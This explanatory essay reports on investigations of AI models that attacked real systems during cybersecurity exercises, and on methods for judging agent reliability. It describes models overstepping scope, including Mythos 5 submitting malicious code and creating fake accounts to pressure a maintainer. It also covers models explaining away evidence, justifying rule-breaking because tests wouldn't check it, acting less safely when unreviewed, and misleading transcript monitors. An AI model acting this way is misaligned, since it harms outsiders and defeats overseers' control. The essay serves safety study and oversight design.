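Anthropic found no sign that any of the models tried to hide what it was doing or pursued any goal other than the flag. The Opus 4.6 version accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the harness kept the exercise going.

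### Was it a false belief?

In its first account of three of these incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, Anthropic attributed them mainly to the models' false belief that everything they could reach was simulated. The models had good reason to believe this, so Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. On this view, better situational understanding would have prevented most of the harm. Opus 4.7 never fitted this explanation well, because it carried on after recognising that its target was real.

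By September Anthropic had changed its mind. It regretted making strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models said. It now blamed biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which it keeps working on its task even when this could hurt someone.

The two accounts predict different things. If a false belief caused the attacks, correcting it should stop them. To test this, Anthropic's researchers took the record of a run up to a chosen point, edited it, and had the model continue from there many times while another model simulated the outside world.

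### What Mythos 5 could recognise

The researchers first checked whether Mythos 5 could tell a real system from a simulated one. They showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from the run without the rest of the record, and the copies judged 79% of the results likely to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly treated new evidence as real in its written reasoning for only three actions, or about 1%. It described the evidence as part of the simulation for 72% of actions and did not address whether it was real for 27%.

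This comparison is slightly unfair to the model, because the fresh copies had a direct question to answer and had presumably not read the false statement that there was no internet access. But some of the model's arguments during the run were very poor. Early on, it wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would not be acceptable. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers it had reached correctly gave the year as 2026. When outside security scanners installed the package, the model took them for scripted actors.

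The researchers also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after settling on its plan, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. That figure dropped to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400, even though it had by then seen far more evidence that the internet was real.

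Its answers also depended on the audience described to it. When the researchers called their question a private note that no operator would see, it acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers instead of 13%. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the estimate to 1–2% or less and defended its next step. Across all cases where it had admitted possible harm, it responded to this follow-up question by withdrawing the admission 56% of the time and by stopping or scaling back only 7% of the time.

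Anthropic also tried a tool that turns a model's internal activity into sentences. At 44 of the 234 points where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the tool's output described them as real, although the model had not written that they were. The tool's output is sometimes made up, so this is only weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not express.

### Stronger evidence, same behaviour

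At action 67, just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, the researchers added clearer signs that the system was real, such as genuine security certificates. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. If the false-belief account were right, the second share should have fallen.

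Capturing a flag in an exercise isn't worth even a small chance of attacking a stranger's computer. The model was unsure whether the internet was real and could have reduced its doubt by checking, but it never tested this systematically.

Mythos 5 behaved differently when the researchers removed the doubt altogether by adding one line stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica. It then never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it. This would have been harmless if it had found one, but Mythos 5 had already mistaken the real internet for a simulation once.

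In another experiment, a user message reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 55% when it had taken one more turn since then, 45% after two turns and 40% after three. Without a reminder it never stopped. The reminder was still in the model's context each time, and three turns is a small part of a run of almost 1,900 actions. Anthropic calls this momentum, and its researchers saw the same pattern in the incidents involving Opus 4.7 and the internal model.

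Biased reasoning can also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads transcripts afterward, flagged about half of Mythos 5's actions when the model's reasoning was removed, but only about 1% when it was included, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. This supports Anthropic's decision to withhold the agent's explanations from auto mode's reviewer. That reviewer would have blocked Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 but mostly not the internal model.

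### A model that stopped, but rarely would have

The internal research model examined the question at greater length. It spent roughly 50,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel, on tests of whether the internet was real, and wrongly concluded that it was inside a complete replica. Its reading of the evidence was biased too. Fresh copies of the model judged 66% of the observations to be signs of a real system, while the model in the original run judged only 31% to be. When the researchers replayed this stage, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

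Much later, the model noticed the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking it. In July, Anthropic had found this encouraging because the model was the newest of the three. But when the researchers replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Inserting a sentence into the model's reasoning that said the situation was real raised this to 100%, while a sentence that said it was simulated lowered it to zero.

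So this model acted on its conclusions, but it seldom drew the right one from the evidence. The researchers also asked it 300 times whether it would go ahead if it knew for certain that its target was real. It said no 225 times, but in 210 of those cases it went ahead anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do.

The pressure to finish the task seems to explain some of this. When the researchers showed the model only unambiguous evidence that its targets were real, it left them alone but always began searching for simulated ones. In another experiment, they gave it a command for ending the exercise without penalty if the environment had failed. After it found that its original target had shut down, it always used the command within four turns.

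### Opus 4.7 responded to authorisation

Opus 4.7 had been looking for a fictional company and found a real one with almost the same name. When the researchers paused the run and asked, 89% of the time it said the company was real, and 75% of the time it said it was authorised to access the company's system. Its best guess was that the organisers had made an arrangement with the company. Professional security testers do attack real companies by arrangement, so knowing that a target is real doesn't settle whether to go ahead.

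The researchers then replayed the attack with different pieces of information added.

| What the researchers added | Replays with any action against the company | Replays that went beyond reading |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

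Evidence about permission made a large difference, while evidence that the company was real made almost none because the model already accepted that it was. Yet in replays of the key moments, Opus 4.7 questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission, without being prompted, in only 1.5% of cases. When the researchers asked who exactly had authorised the attack, and whether that authorisation covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that it had no permission.

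Asking Opus 4.7 a single question could therefore badly mislead a maintainer. The model usually answered "Are you authorised?" with a confident yes, but it answered "Who authorised you?" correctly.

### The UK institute's replays

The UK incident happened during the institute's own security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it.

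Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this run from just before the model submitted the code. The harness periodically summarises earlier work on long tasks, and the model continues from that summary. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, all suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model carry on or asked it about the maintainer.

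With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that continuing would be out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every replay. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

The position of the added information could explain why one line from Anthropic stopped Mythos 5's original plan while 16 additions failed in the other incident. Anthropic put its line in the latest result, where the model would read it just before acting, while Järviniemi and colleagues put theirs in a summary of past work. This explanation would fit the reminders that became less effective within three turns. But the two incidents also differ in other ways, and nobody has tested the same sentence in both positions.

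Six of the seven models in this comparison, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. As with Opus 4.7, the wording of the question mattered. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behaviour in just three models, all versions of Claude. When no question prompted them, the models reasoned explicitly about the harm in between 11% and 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model.

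Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception and didn't attack. Its reasoning more often included the possibility that this was a test of its alignment, which may partly explain its restraint.

### Newer models, and the limits of replays

Anthropic also built simulated scenarios resembling the incidents and ran several models through them from the start. In the first, a model could find the flag only by going outside the stated scope, and the researchers counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outsider's system or deceiving someone. In the second, a model could finish an ordinary technical job only by getting past the boundary of its sandbox.

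| Model | Severely harmful action in a security exercise | Attempted to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |

The newer models clearly do better than Mythos 5, but their remaining failures are harder to interpret. In the security exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only in runs where they had correctly said that the environment was simulated. If a careful person would also have recognised the simulation, there is little wrong with the models' judgement. But Mythos 5 said the same thing when it was on the real internet, so a deployer can't be much reassured that the newer models were right in this exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

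The replays have a different weakness because they start partway through a run in which a model has already behaved badly, and the model being tested may continue in the same style. Newer models picked up from another model's mistakes, often for a single turn. Models also graded most of the results, and the researchers have more confidence in differences between conditions, such as the drop from 69% to 23% for Opus 4.7, than in any single rate. The overall improvements also don't hold everywhere. At the point where the internal model had recognised a real company and stopped, Mythos 5.1 backed off in about 14% of replays and Opus 5 in none.

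Training can reduce the bias directly. Anthropic had created tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, and rewarded the model only for accepting this and not trying to get around it. It left these tasks out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy, and staff found the version without them more usable. It now considers leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, a version of Mythos 5 with more training of this kind averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. These tasks teach a model when to stop, so it may have improved without understanding the consequences of its actions any better.

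### Giving an agent a forecast

If agents fail to consider consequences while they work, software could show them a forecast before each action. The November 2026 study *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* tested this in simulated office work and simulated household chores. It compared three arrangements. In the first, the agent had no outside forecasts. In the second, it could ask a predictor what an action would lead to, then decide for itself what to do. In the third, the predictor checked each eligible action and could block it, in which case the agent had to propose another.

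The main comparison used the same model as both agent and predictor, so it comes close to testing whether a model's own foresight improves its behavior. The table gives the results for office work on scales from 0 to 100. A higher safety score means fewer or less serious breaches of the rules on tools, data and information flow.

| Model | Safety, no forecasts | Safety, optional forecasts | Safety, predictor can block | Completion, no forecasts | Completion, predictor can block |
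|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Optional forecasts made two of the four models slightly less safe. The agents asked for a forecast in only 25% to 47% of the office tasks. When they did, they usually changed their next action, but at most 20% of the recorded changes turned an unsafe action into a safe one. Some agents treated a forecast of no risk as permission. In one task, an agent consulted the predictor because it was about to file a formal report that it could not withdraw. The predictor found no violation, the agent filed the report, and the evaluator recorded a breach of the access rules.

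Letting the predictor block actions improved safety for all four models in office work. In the household tasks, it raised the share of tasks that Gemini 3.7 Flash completed safely from 20% to 33% but lowered the share for the other three. It also used about 6.3 times as much text per task in office work and 3.2 times as much in the household tasks.

Part of the problem is that forecasts miss dangers, and a predictor's overall accuracy, like a reviewer's approval rate, doesn't show how many. Several predictors identified a much smaller share of risky steps when they had to predict beyond the next action.

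### Safer with a useless explanation

The researchers then deliberately degraded the forecasts on office tasks, in the setup where the predictor could block actions. In one version, they replaced the predictor's explanation with irrelevant text, such as a remark that the workspace contained several folders. Qwen3.5-27B's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, but its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9.

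This version kept the predictor's verdict on whether an action was risky, as did four of the five ways the researchers spoiled the forecasts. The experiment therefore suggests that Qwen was safer because the predictor stopped it, and that the explanation mostly helped Qwen find an acceptable way to finish. It doesn't show that the forecasts were worthless. Gemini, by contrast, acted somewhat less safely and completed fewer tasks when the explanation was empty, irrelevant or garbled.

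In the fifth version, the researchers reversed the verdict too, so that the predictor allowed actions it rated risky and blocked those it rated safe. Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1, but its completion score fell to 13.7, and an agent that gets so little done has few chances to break a rule.

Another experiment replaced the forecasts with verified results, obtained by running each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment. This raised Gemini's safety score from 72.2 to 82.4, but Qwen and GLM did no better than they had with ordinary forecasts. A verified result covers only one action, and the agent can still go wrong later.

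In one household task, for example, an agent was about to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The predictor blocked the action and advised switching the strip off first. The agent tried, but the simulated strip had no switch it could use, so the agent proposed pouring again. The predictor noted that the strip was still live, but this time it rated the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, and let the agent pour. The danger had not changed, and the agent and the predictor had both identified it correctly.

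### Recognising, keeping in view and acting

An agent's understanding prevents harm only if the agent recognises a relevant fact, remembers it while working, and acts on it. The maintainer's agent might recognise that a colleague needs a branch, but forget this forty steps later or decide that tidying up matters more.

Mythos 5 had trouble with the last two. Fresh copies recognised most of the evidence that the system was real, but during the long run the model explained that evidence away or ignored it. When the researchers made the evidence hard to miss at action 67, the model acknowledged the danger but was as likely as before to go ahead. Opus 4.7 mainly failed to keep considering whether it had permission. It could answer that question correctly under pressure, and it usually held back when a notice raised it.

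A rough calculation shows why this matters for testing. Let *r* be the probability that an agent recognises a danger when someone asks about it. Let *k* be the probability that it still has the danger in view when it comes to act, if it can recognise it, and *a* the probability that it then holds back. If nothing else would stop the agent, it holds back with probability

*r* × *k* × *a*.

With *r* = 0.95, *k* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.8, this is 38%. Perfect recognition would raise it only to 40%, while keeping the danger in view every time would raise it to 76%. Someone who tested this agent only with questions would measure 95%.

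Asking an agent to forecast the result of an action measures only *r*, while watching it work measures all three together. But a short task may make *k* look higher than it is, because the agent chooses within a few turns of reading the warning. Reminders faded in Anthropic's replays, which suggests that a test should put a long stretch of work between the warning and the choice.

The three probabilities can also change with the job. An agent that badly needs one more step to finish in effect has a motive to read the evidence differently, stop thinking about it and discount it. In most tests of understanding, an agent answers questions about a danger when nothing depends on its answers. The internal research model promised 225 times to leave a real target alone, but nearly always found a reason why the promise didn't apply to the target it was dealing with.

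### Would better instructions be enough?

The same experiments also support a more hopeful reading, because clear information did change what the models did. Mythos 5 abandoned its original plan when one line removed all doubt about the host, and it stopped 90% of the time after a fresh reminder of scope. Opus 4.7 left the company alone when the operator told it to, and the internal model gave up willingly once it had a proper way to do so. In July, Anthropic thought a prompt stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet altogether. If so, what deployers tell agents may deserve more attention than what agents understand.

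This is a good reply, and much of it is easy to put into practice. A list of permitted systems is better than a description of the surroundings, because the person writing it doesn't have to know about every hazard. Nobody running the four exercises knew that the internet was open, so their description was wrong. A list would still have excluded the real companies, because it forbids anything it doesn't name. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred the same default, refusing every request that no rule permits. Deployers can also give the agent a working way to report that a task is impossible, which might have ended the Opus 4.6 run at the first attempt.

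The timing is harder because an instruction at the start of a run may have little effect a thousand actions later, so the harness would have to repeat it just before each consequential action. Even then, a model that has found a reason to disregard one reminder can use the same reason to disregard the next. The experiments also don't show whether a model would start to ignore a message it had seen several hundred times, as people do with permission prompts.

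The harness also has to identify consequential actions without relying on the agent to notice them. A fixed rule can trigger the reminder before any upload or deletion. But software that can recognise an upload to an unlisted system can also block it, and a block, unlike the reminder, doesn't become less effective after three turns. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have occurred if the exercises had been cut off from the internet, as it had intended.

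## How much does a good record prove?

Until it found these incidents, Anthropic had not reported its models doing anything so serious. An agent with a clean record may be careful, or it may just not have faced the situation in which it would go wrong. The second explanation becomes less likely as the record gets longer, and simple statistics give an idea of how long the record has to be.

### How many clean trials are enough?

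Suppose an agent gets each action wrong with probability *p*. Its chance of getting *n* actions right in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5%, a clean run of *n* actions is good evidence that the true error rate is lower than *p*. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives, for small *p*,

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after *n* clean trials, we can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/*n*.

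Even after 2,000 approved deletions, the maintainer's agent could still be wrong as often as once in 670. If an error costs $10,000, the expected loss is up to $15 per deletion, while a review costs $2. The expected loss falls below the cost of review only if the error rate is below 1 in 5,000, and showing that would take about 15,000 clean trials. If only irreversible actions count, and they make up 0.8% of tool calls as in Anthropic's study of real use, the agent would need about 1.9 million calls, which would take more than five years at 1,000 calls a day.

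| Loss from one error | Error rate below which a $2 review isn't worth it | Clean trials needed | Tool calls, if 0.8% count as trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 in 50 | 150 | 19,000 |
| $1,000 | 1 in 500 | 1,500 | 190,000 |
| $10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 | 1.9 million |
| $1,000,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1.5 million | 190 million |

A backup that cuts the loss from $10,000 to $100 therefore also cuts the record the agent needs from 15,000 trials to 150.

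The standard is hard to meet even for a good agent. An agent that makes one error per 10,000 actions is twice as reliable as the $10,000 job requires, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 15,000 trials without an error. If it makes one error, it needs about 23,700 trials in total to meet the standard. Amazon's trust score uses a much shorter record, the agent's last 50 actions. Even if all 50 are free of errors, they rule out only error rates above about 6%.

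### What the arithmetic assumes

The formula treats the trials as independent, but agents tend to repeat their mistakes. Suppose the 15,000 deletions came from 50 projects with 300 branches each. If the agent understands how one team names its branches, it will probably get most of that team's branches right, so the later deletions add little new evidence. A standard correction divides the number of trials by

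1 + (*m* − 1)*r*,

where *m* is the number of trials per project and *r* measures how similar the results within a project are, from 0 to 1. If *r* is only 0.1, the 15,000 deletions are worth about 485 independent ones. They would then show an error rate below about 1 in 160.

A good record also proves little unless the trials resemble the work the agent will do. A record of handling thousands of emails without planted instructions is almost no evidence of how the agent will handle the first email that contains one.

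Someone also has to notice the errors. If reviewers catch half of them, the agent needs twice as many clean trials. If they catch 13.6%, as Anthropic's paid testers did with planted commands, it needs about 110,000 clean trials. Errors can also stay hidden for months. The incident with the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 happened in January 2026, but Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed the batch that contained it. Staff found that batch in August while assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

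Finally, the deployer must not pick the agent because its record is clean. If a company tries 20 agents that each err once in 1,000 actions on average, it can expect about three of them to get through 2,000 actions without a mistake by luck, even though they are no more reliable than the others.

### When the agent or its work changes

Few companies will run the same agent for five years, and a change to the model or the harness can make an old record a poor guide. In Anthropic's simulated security exercise, four Claude models of the previous generation took a severely harmful action in 21% to 39% of runs, while Mythos 5 did so in 82%. The software that ran the exercise tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, but the jump shows how misleading it can be to judge a new model by its predecessors' record.

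Zhang and Zhang list six kinds of change that should prompt a fresh look at an agent's permissions.

| What changes | Example | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| What controls the agent | A new model, instruction or lasting memory | Assess the agent again |
| What it can reach | A new tool or password, or new code behind an old tool | Work out the possible effects again |
| Who does the work | A new sub-agent | Give it only what its part of the task needs |
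| Phase of the task | From drafting to sending, or from testing to publishing | Check before the new phase begins |
| What it trusts | Text from a web page becomes a lasting memory | Track where the text came from |
| How others enforce its limits | A weaker sandbox or approval rule | Stop until someone with higher authority approves |

Changes in an agent's memory are easy to overlook because the agent may look the same from outside. Zhang and Zhang cite research in which agents became less safe in risky situations after learning from ordinary, harmless experience. They also cite work in which an attacker used lessons that were correct in one setting to teach an agent a harmful general rule.

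An agent's move to a new phase of work, such as from drafting emails to sending them, also calls for new evidence. A year of good drafts shows that an agent writes well, but it is much weaker evidence that the agent knows when not to send an email. Promotion is itself such a change, because the agent earned its record while a person checked its work, and after promotion the person stops checking. In the AURA-Eval tests, models often acted unsafely once nobody would review their actions, even in cases they had handled safely before.

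Shajari deals with such changes by asking whether each piece of evidence is valid and whether it applies to the present situation. A genuine test report from March may still be valid in June but apply only to a model that the company has since replaced. New evidence might also lower a trading agent's limit while an approved order is waiting in a queue. Shajari's system numbers each version of the agent's authority, so it can reject an order approved under version 41 if version 42 is in force when the order reaches the front.

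### Records that agents write themselves

An agent can shape its own record without intending to deceive anyone. If the maintainer's agent chooses which branches to propose for deletion, it can build a perfect record just by being cautious and leaving the difficult ones alone.

Test results can mislead in a similar way. During Mythos 5's training, a monitoring model flagged about 2% to 3% of episodes for mild forms of biased reasoning. In 42% of the flagged episodes, Mythos 5 justified breaking a rule by reasoning that the tests wouldn't check it. In one, it recognised that force-quitting a program was technically a violation, but reasoned that the grading covered only the final state of the files. A clean result from such a test would correctly describe the files without showing that the agent was willing to break a rule.

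Zhang and Zhang conclude that if an agent can produce all the evidence required for each promotion, the deployer should assume that an attacker who controls the agent can take it to the top level. The deployer then can't claim the security of the agent's current level. To make a lower level secure, every route to a higher level must require something the agent can't produce, such as an outside evaluation or a person's signature.

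### A ceiling that no record can raise

Zhang and Zhang's own model, published in July 2026, lets a record affect an agent's permissions without making anyone's security depend on it. When a user grants authority to an agent, the grant fixes three things:

1. a ceiling *B*, the set of all effects the agent may ever bring about under this grant;
2. a starting authority *P*₀, which lies within *B*;
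3. a list of the kinds of change the grant can survive.

A monitor outside the agent then keeps track of changes. If it sees one that is not on the list, it suspends the grant before the next action, even if the agent is asking for nothing beyond the ceiling. Otherwise the grant continues, and the agent's active authority can move. The system may narrow it at any time. Any other change, including a swap of one right for another, requires the evidence that the grant specifies. In every case the monitor calculates the active authority at time *t* as

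*P*ₜ = *P*ₜᵖʳᵒᵖ ∩ *B*,

where *P*ₜᵖʳᵒᵖ is the proposed authority. The symbol ∩ means that the agent gets only what appears in both sets. Only the user can replace *B*, by issuing a new grant.

The theorem says that every protected effect of the agent's actions falls within a ceiling that the user issued, however much the agent changes, if four conditions hold:

1. The monitor checks every action that could have a protected effect.
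2. An action's real effects never go beyond those the monitor verified.
3. All active authority, including any passed to sub-agents, lies within a ceiling the user issued.
4. The agent cannot alter the monitor.

The proof is one line. For any action *a* that the monitor allows when the system is in state *S*ₜ,

Eff(*S*ₜ, *a*) ⊆ Req(*a*) ⊆ *P*ₜ ⊆ *B*.

The first step in the chain is the second condition, that real effects stay within verified ones. The next step holds because the monitor allows an action only if the active authority covers its verified effects. The last step is the third condition. Because the monitor checks every action and the agent can't tamper with the monitor, the chain covers everything the agent does. The proof doesn't use the agent's record, so a false record cannot invalidate it.

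A mistaken monitor can repeatedly approve actions whose real effects exceed the agent's permission ceiling. Zhang and Zhang describe a harness that loads a new network tool without updating the monitor. The agent then asks to run the project's tests, which it is allowed to do, but with the output going to an outside server. The monitor classifies the request as a local test run and approves it. The agent can repeat this any number of times.

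### Tidying branches under a ceiling

The maintainer could use this model for her branch-tidying agent. She sets a ceiling that includes reading the project and deleting any branch that has a backup out of the agent's reach. At first, the agent can only read and suggest. It can delete only after making 150 correct decisions in a row about branches that she picks at random and checks herself. Backups limit the loss from an error to about $100, so 150 is enough by the earlier calculation, provided the branches are varied enough to count as independent trials.

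When the agent has done this, its harness proposes giving it the rights to read, to delete backed-up branches, and to rewrite the main branch's history. The monitor compares the proposal with the ceiling and activates the first two. The third exceeds the ceiling, so the agent can't earn it however good its record becomes.

Six months later, the company switches to a new model. The maintainer had not listed a model change among the changes that leave the grant in force, so the monitor suspends it. She issues a new grant, which again allows only reading and suggesting at first. At 15 decisions a day, the new model could earn permission to delete in two weeks.

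If the record misled her and the agent deletes every backed-up branch in the project, her colleagues will spend an afternoon restoring them but lose no work. Because the harm can't be worse than that, it is reasonable for her to act on a record that would be much too short for a more dangerous permission.

An agent's rights tend to expand to the maximum allowed and stay there, because evidence that once justified a right usually continues to justify it. Zhang and Zhang suggest letting rights lapse if the agent hasn't used them for a while. This reduces the harm from accidents, but an attacker who controls the agent could earn the rights back the same way as before.

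The theorem does not cover whether an action is what the user wanted, so the agent could delete the wrong branches without exceeding its ceiling. It could also read a secret in one permitted action and reveal it in another, because the theorem covers each effect separately and not the flow of information between them. Zhang and Zhang do not offer a general method for choosing the ceiling, which protects little if it is too high and interrupts useful work if it is too low. They have not measured how often agents outgrow their grants in practice or how often a monitor would suspend one unnecessarily. Their approach also depends on noticing changes, and a company that rents its AI model from a provider may not learn that the provider has altered it.

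### Tests that the model recognises

Tests could supply the missing trials much faster than ordinary work. A developer could run 15,000 simulated deletions overnight, using only difficult cases, and nobody would lose any data. But the results are useful only if the model behaves the same way outside the test.

Models increasingly notice when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses results from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. For that system card, an investigator with access to the model's internal activity examined transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavioural tests, and a judge then scored them. In 43% of transcripts, the judge found that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. The figures were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

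As cheema points out, this doesn't show how the model's behaviour changed. It might have been more careful or, as Mythos 5 apparently was in the security exercises, less careful. A model could also recognise every test and still act as it would in real use. cheema calls this consistency "evaluation invariance" and argues that Anthropic should measure it directly. For anyone using tests as a record, it matters more than how often the model recognises a test. If a model behaved better than it would in real use in 43% of tests, the developer could discard those and would need about 26,000 tests instead of 15,000. But the developer would first have to know which ones they were, and the tests a model recognises may well be the ones about dangerous actions.

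Experts disagree about how much good test results prove when a model may know it is being tested. In its review of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were, because the model's awareness of being tested could have weakened them. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of better training or because they recognized the test. If recognition is the reason, the improvement may not carry over to real work.

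### Tests that gave no warning

Testing can also miss a problem because nobody thought to test the situation that triggers it. Anthropic admits that its pre-release testing did not reveal that Mythos 5 was capable of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its intended scope. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about a fifth of the UK institute's runs, but a problem that common in one setting may never appear in a million runs of another. The variety of tests can therefore matter more than their number.

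The alignment tests were also too imprecise to settle which version of Mythos 5 to release. The version trained without the tasks that reward accepting failure did slightly worse than one trained with them. But the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs, so it released the version its staff preferred. Anthropic has since added a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution to its tests, and is adapting others to cover runs of thousands of steps and groups of agents.

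### METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses whether misalignment in its models could lead to catastrophic harm. Its case that the models have no severe hidden misalignment relies partly on the track record of earlier Anthropic models. It also relies on deliberate attempts to train misaligned models, an examination of how the current models were trained, and alignment tests. The report acknowledges that a model's tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

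Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk had been low as of July, mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

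If that is right, the good record so far is weak evidence about future models. A weak agent can go years without causing a catastrophe because it isn't able to cause one, and that stops being true as the agent improves.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote, though it made no redactions. METR has much wider access for its separate investigation of the four security incidents, including to Anthropic's staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

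### Is monitored real use better evidence?

Someone who distrusts tests could instead monitor what agents do in real use. The agent then has no test to recognise, and real use includes problems that no tester would think of. A developer can also combine records from thousands of customers. Anthropic's study of real use covered about 8,000 apparently irreversible calls, so two samples of that size would provide the 15,000 trials that one agent would take five years to collect.

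This reply is strong for common mistakes. If an agent deletes the wrong file once in 200 attempts, its developer should find out quickly, at least from complaints. The reply also helps when the model changes, because a developer can gather a new record within days of a release.

But someone has to decide whether each of the 15,000 actions was right, and the person who could tell may be a colleague who hasn't yet noticed that the agent deleted a branch. A combined record also mixes many harnesses and jobs. It can show that a model makes few mistakes on average even if one company's agent, with an unusual tool and a badly written instruction, makes them every week.

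Monitoring is weakest for rare and severe failures. To show that they occur in fewer than one in a million irreversible actions, a developer would need to observe about 3 million such actions without a failure. If 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, that would take 375 million tool calls. Anthropic searched on roughly that scale after finding the fourth incident. It scanned about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests, training and other internal work, for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs, and no others as serious. If Claude had wrongly flagged just 0.1% of those 9.2 million transcripts, staff would have had to check more than 9,000 false alarms to find seven real cases.

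A search like this also comes after the harm. Anthropic has since built monitors that stop a test or training run as soon as a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet, and it reports that they reliably catch behaviour like that in the incidents. The monitors respond to a boundary that someone set in advance, so they work more like a fixed limit than a record.

Without such a boundary, a monitor may depend on the agent's understanding of its actions. Anthropic found that its after-the-fact monitor would have flagged the internal research model's run, but probably only because the model noticed the harm and wrote about it. An agent that never realises what it has done leaves less evidence for such a monitor to find, so its record may look cleaner.
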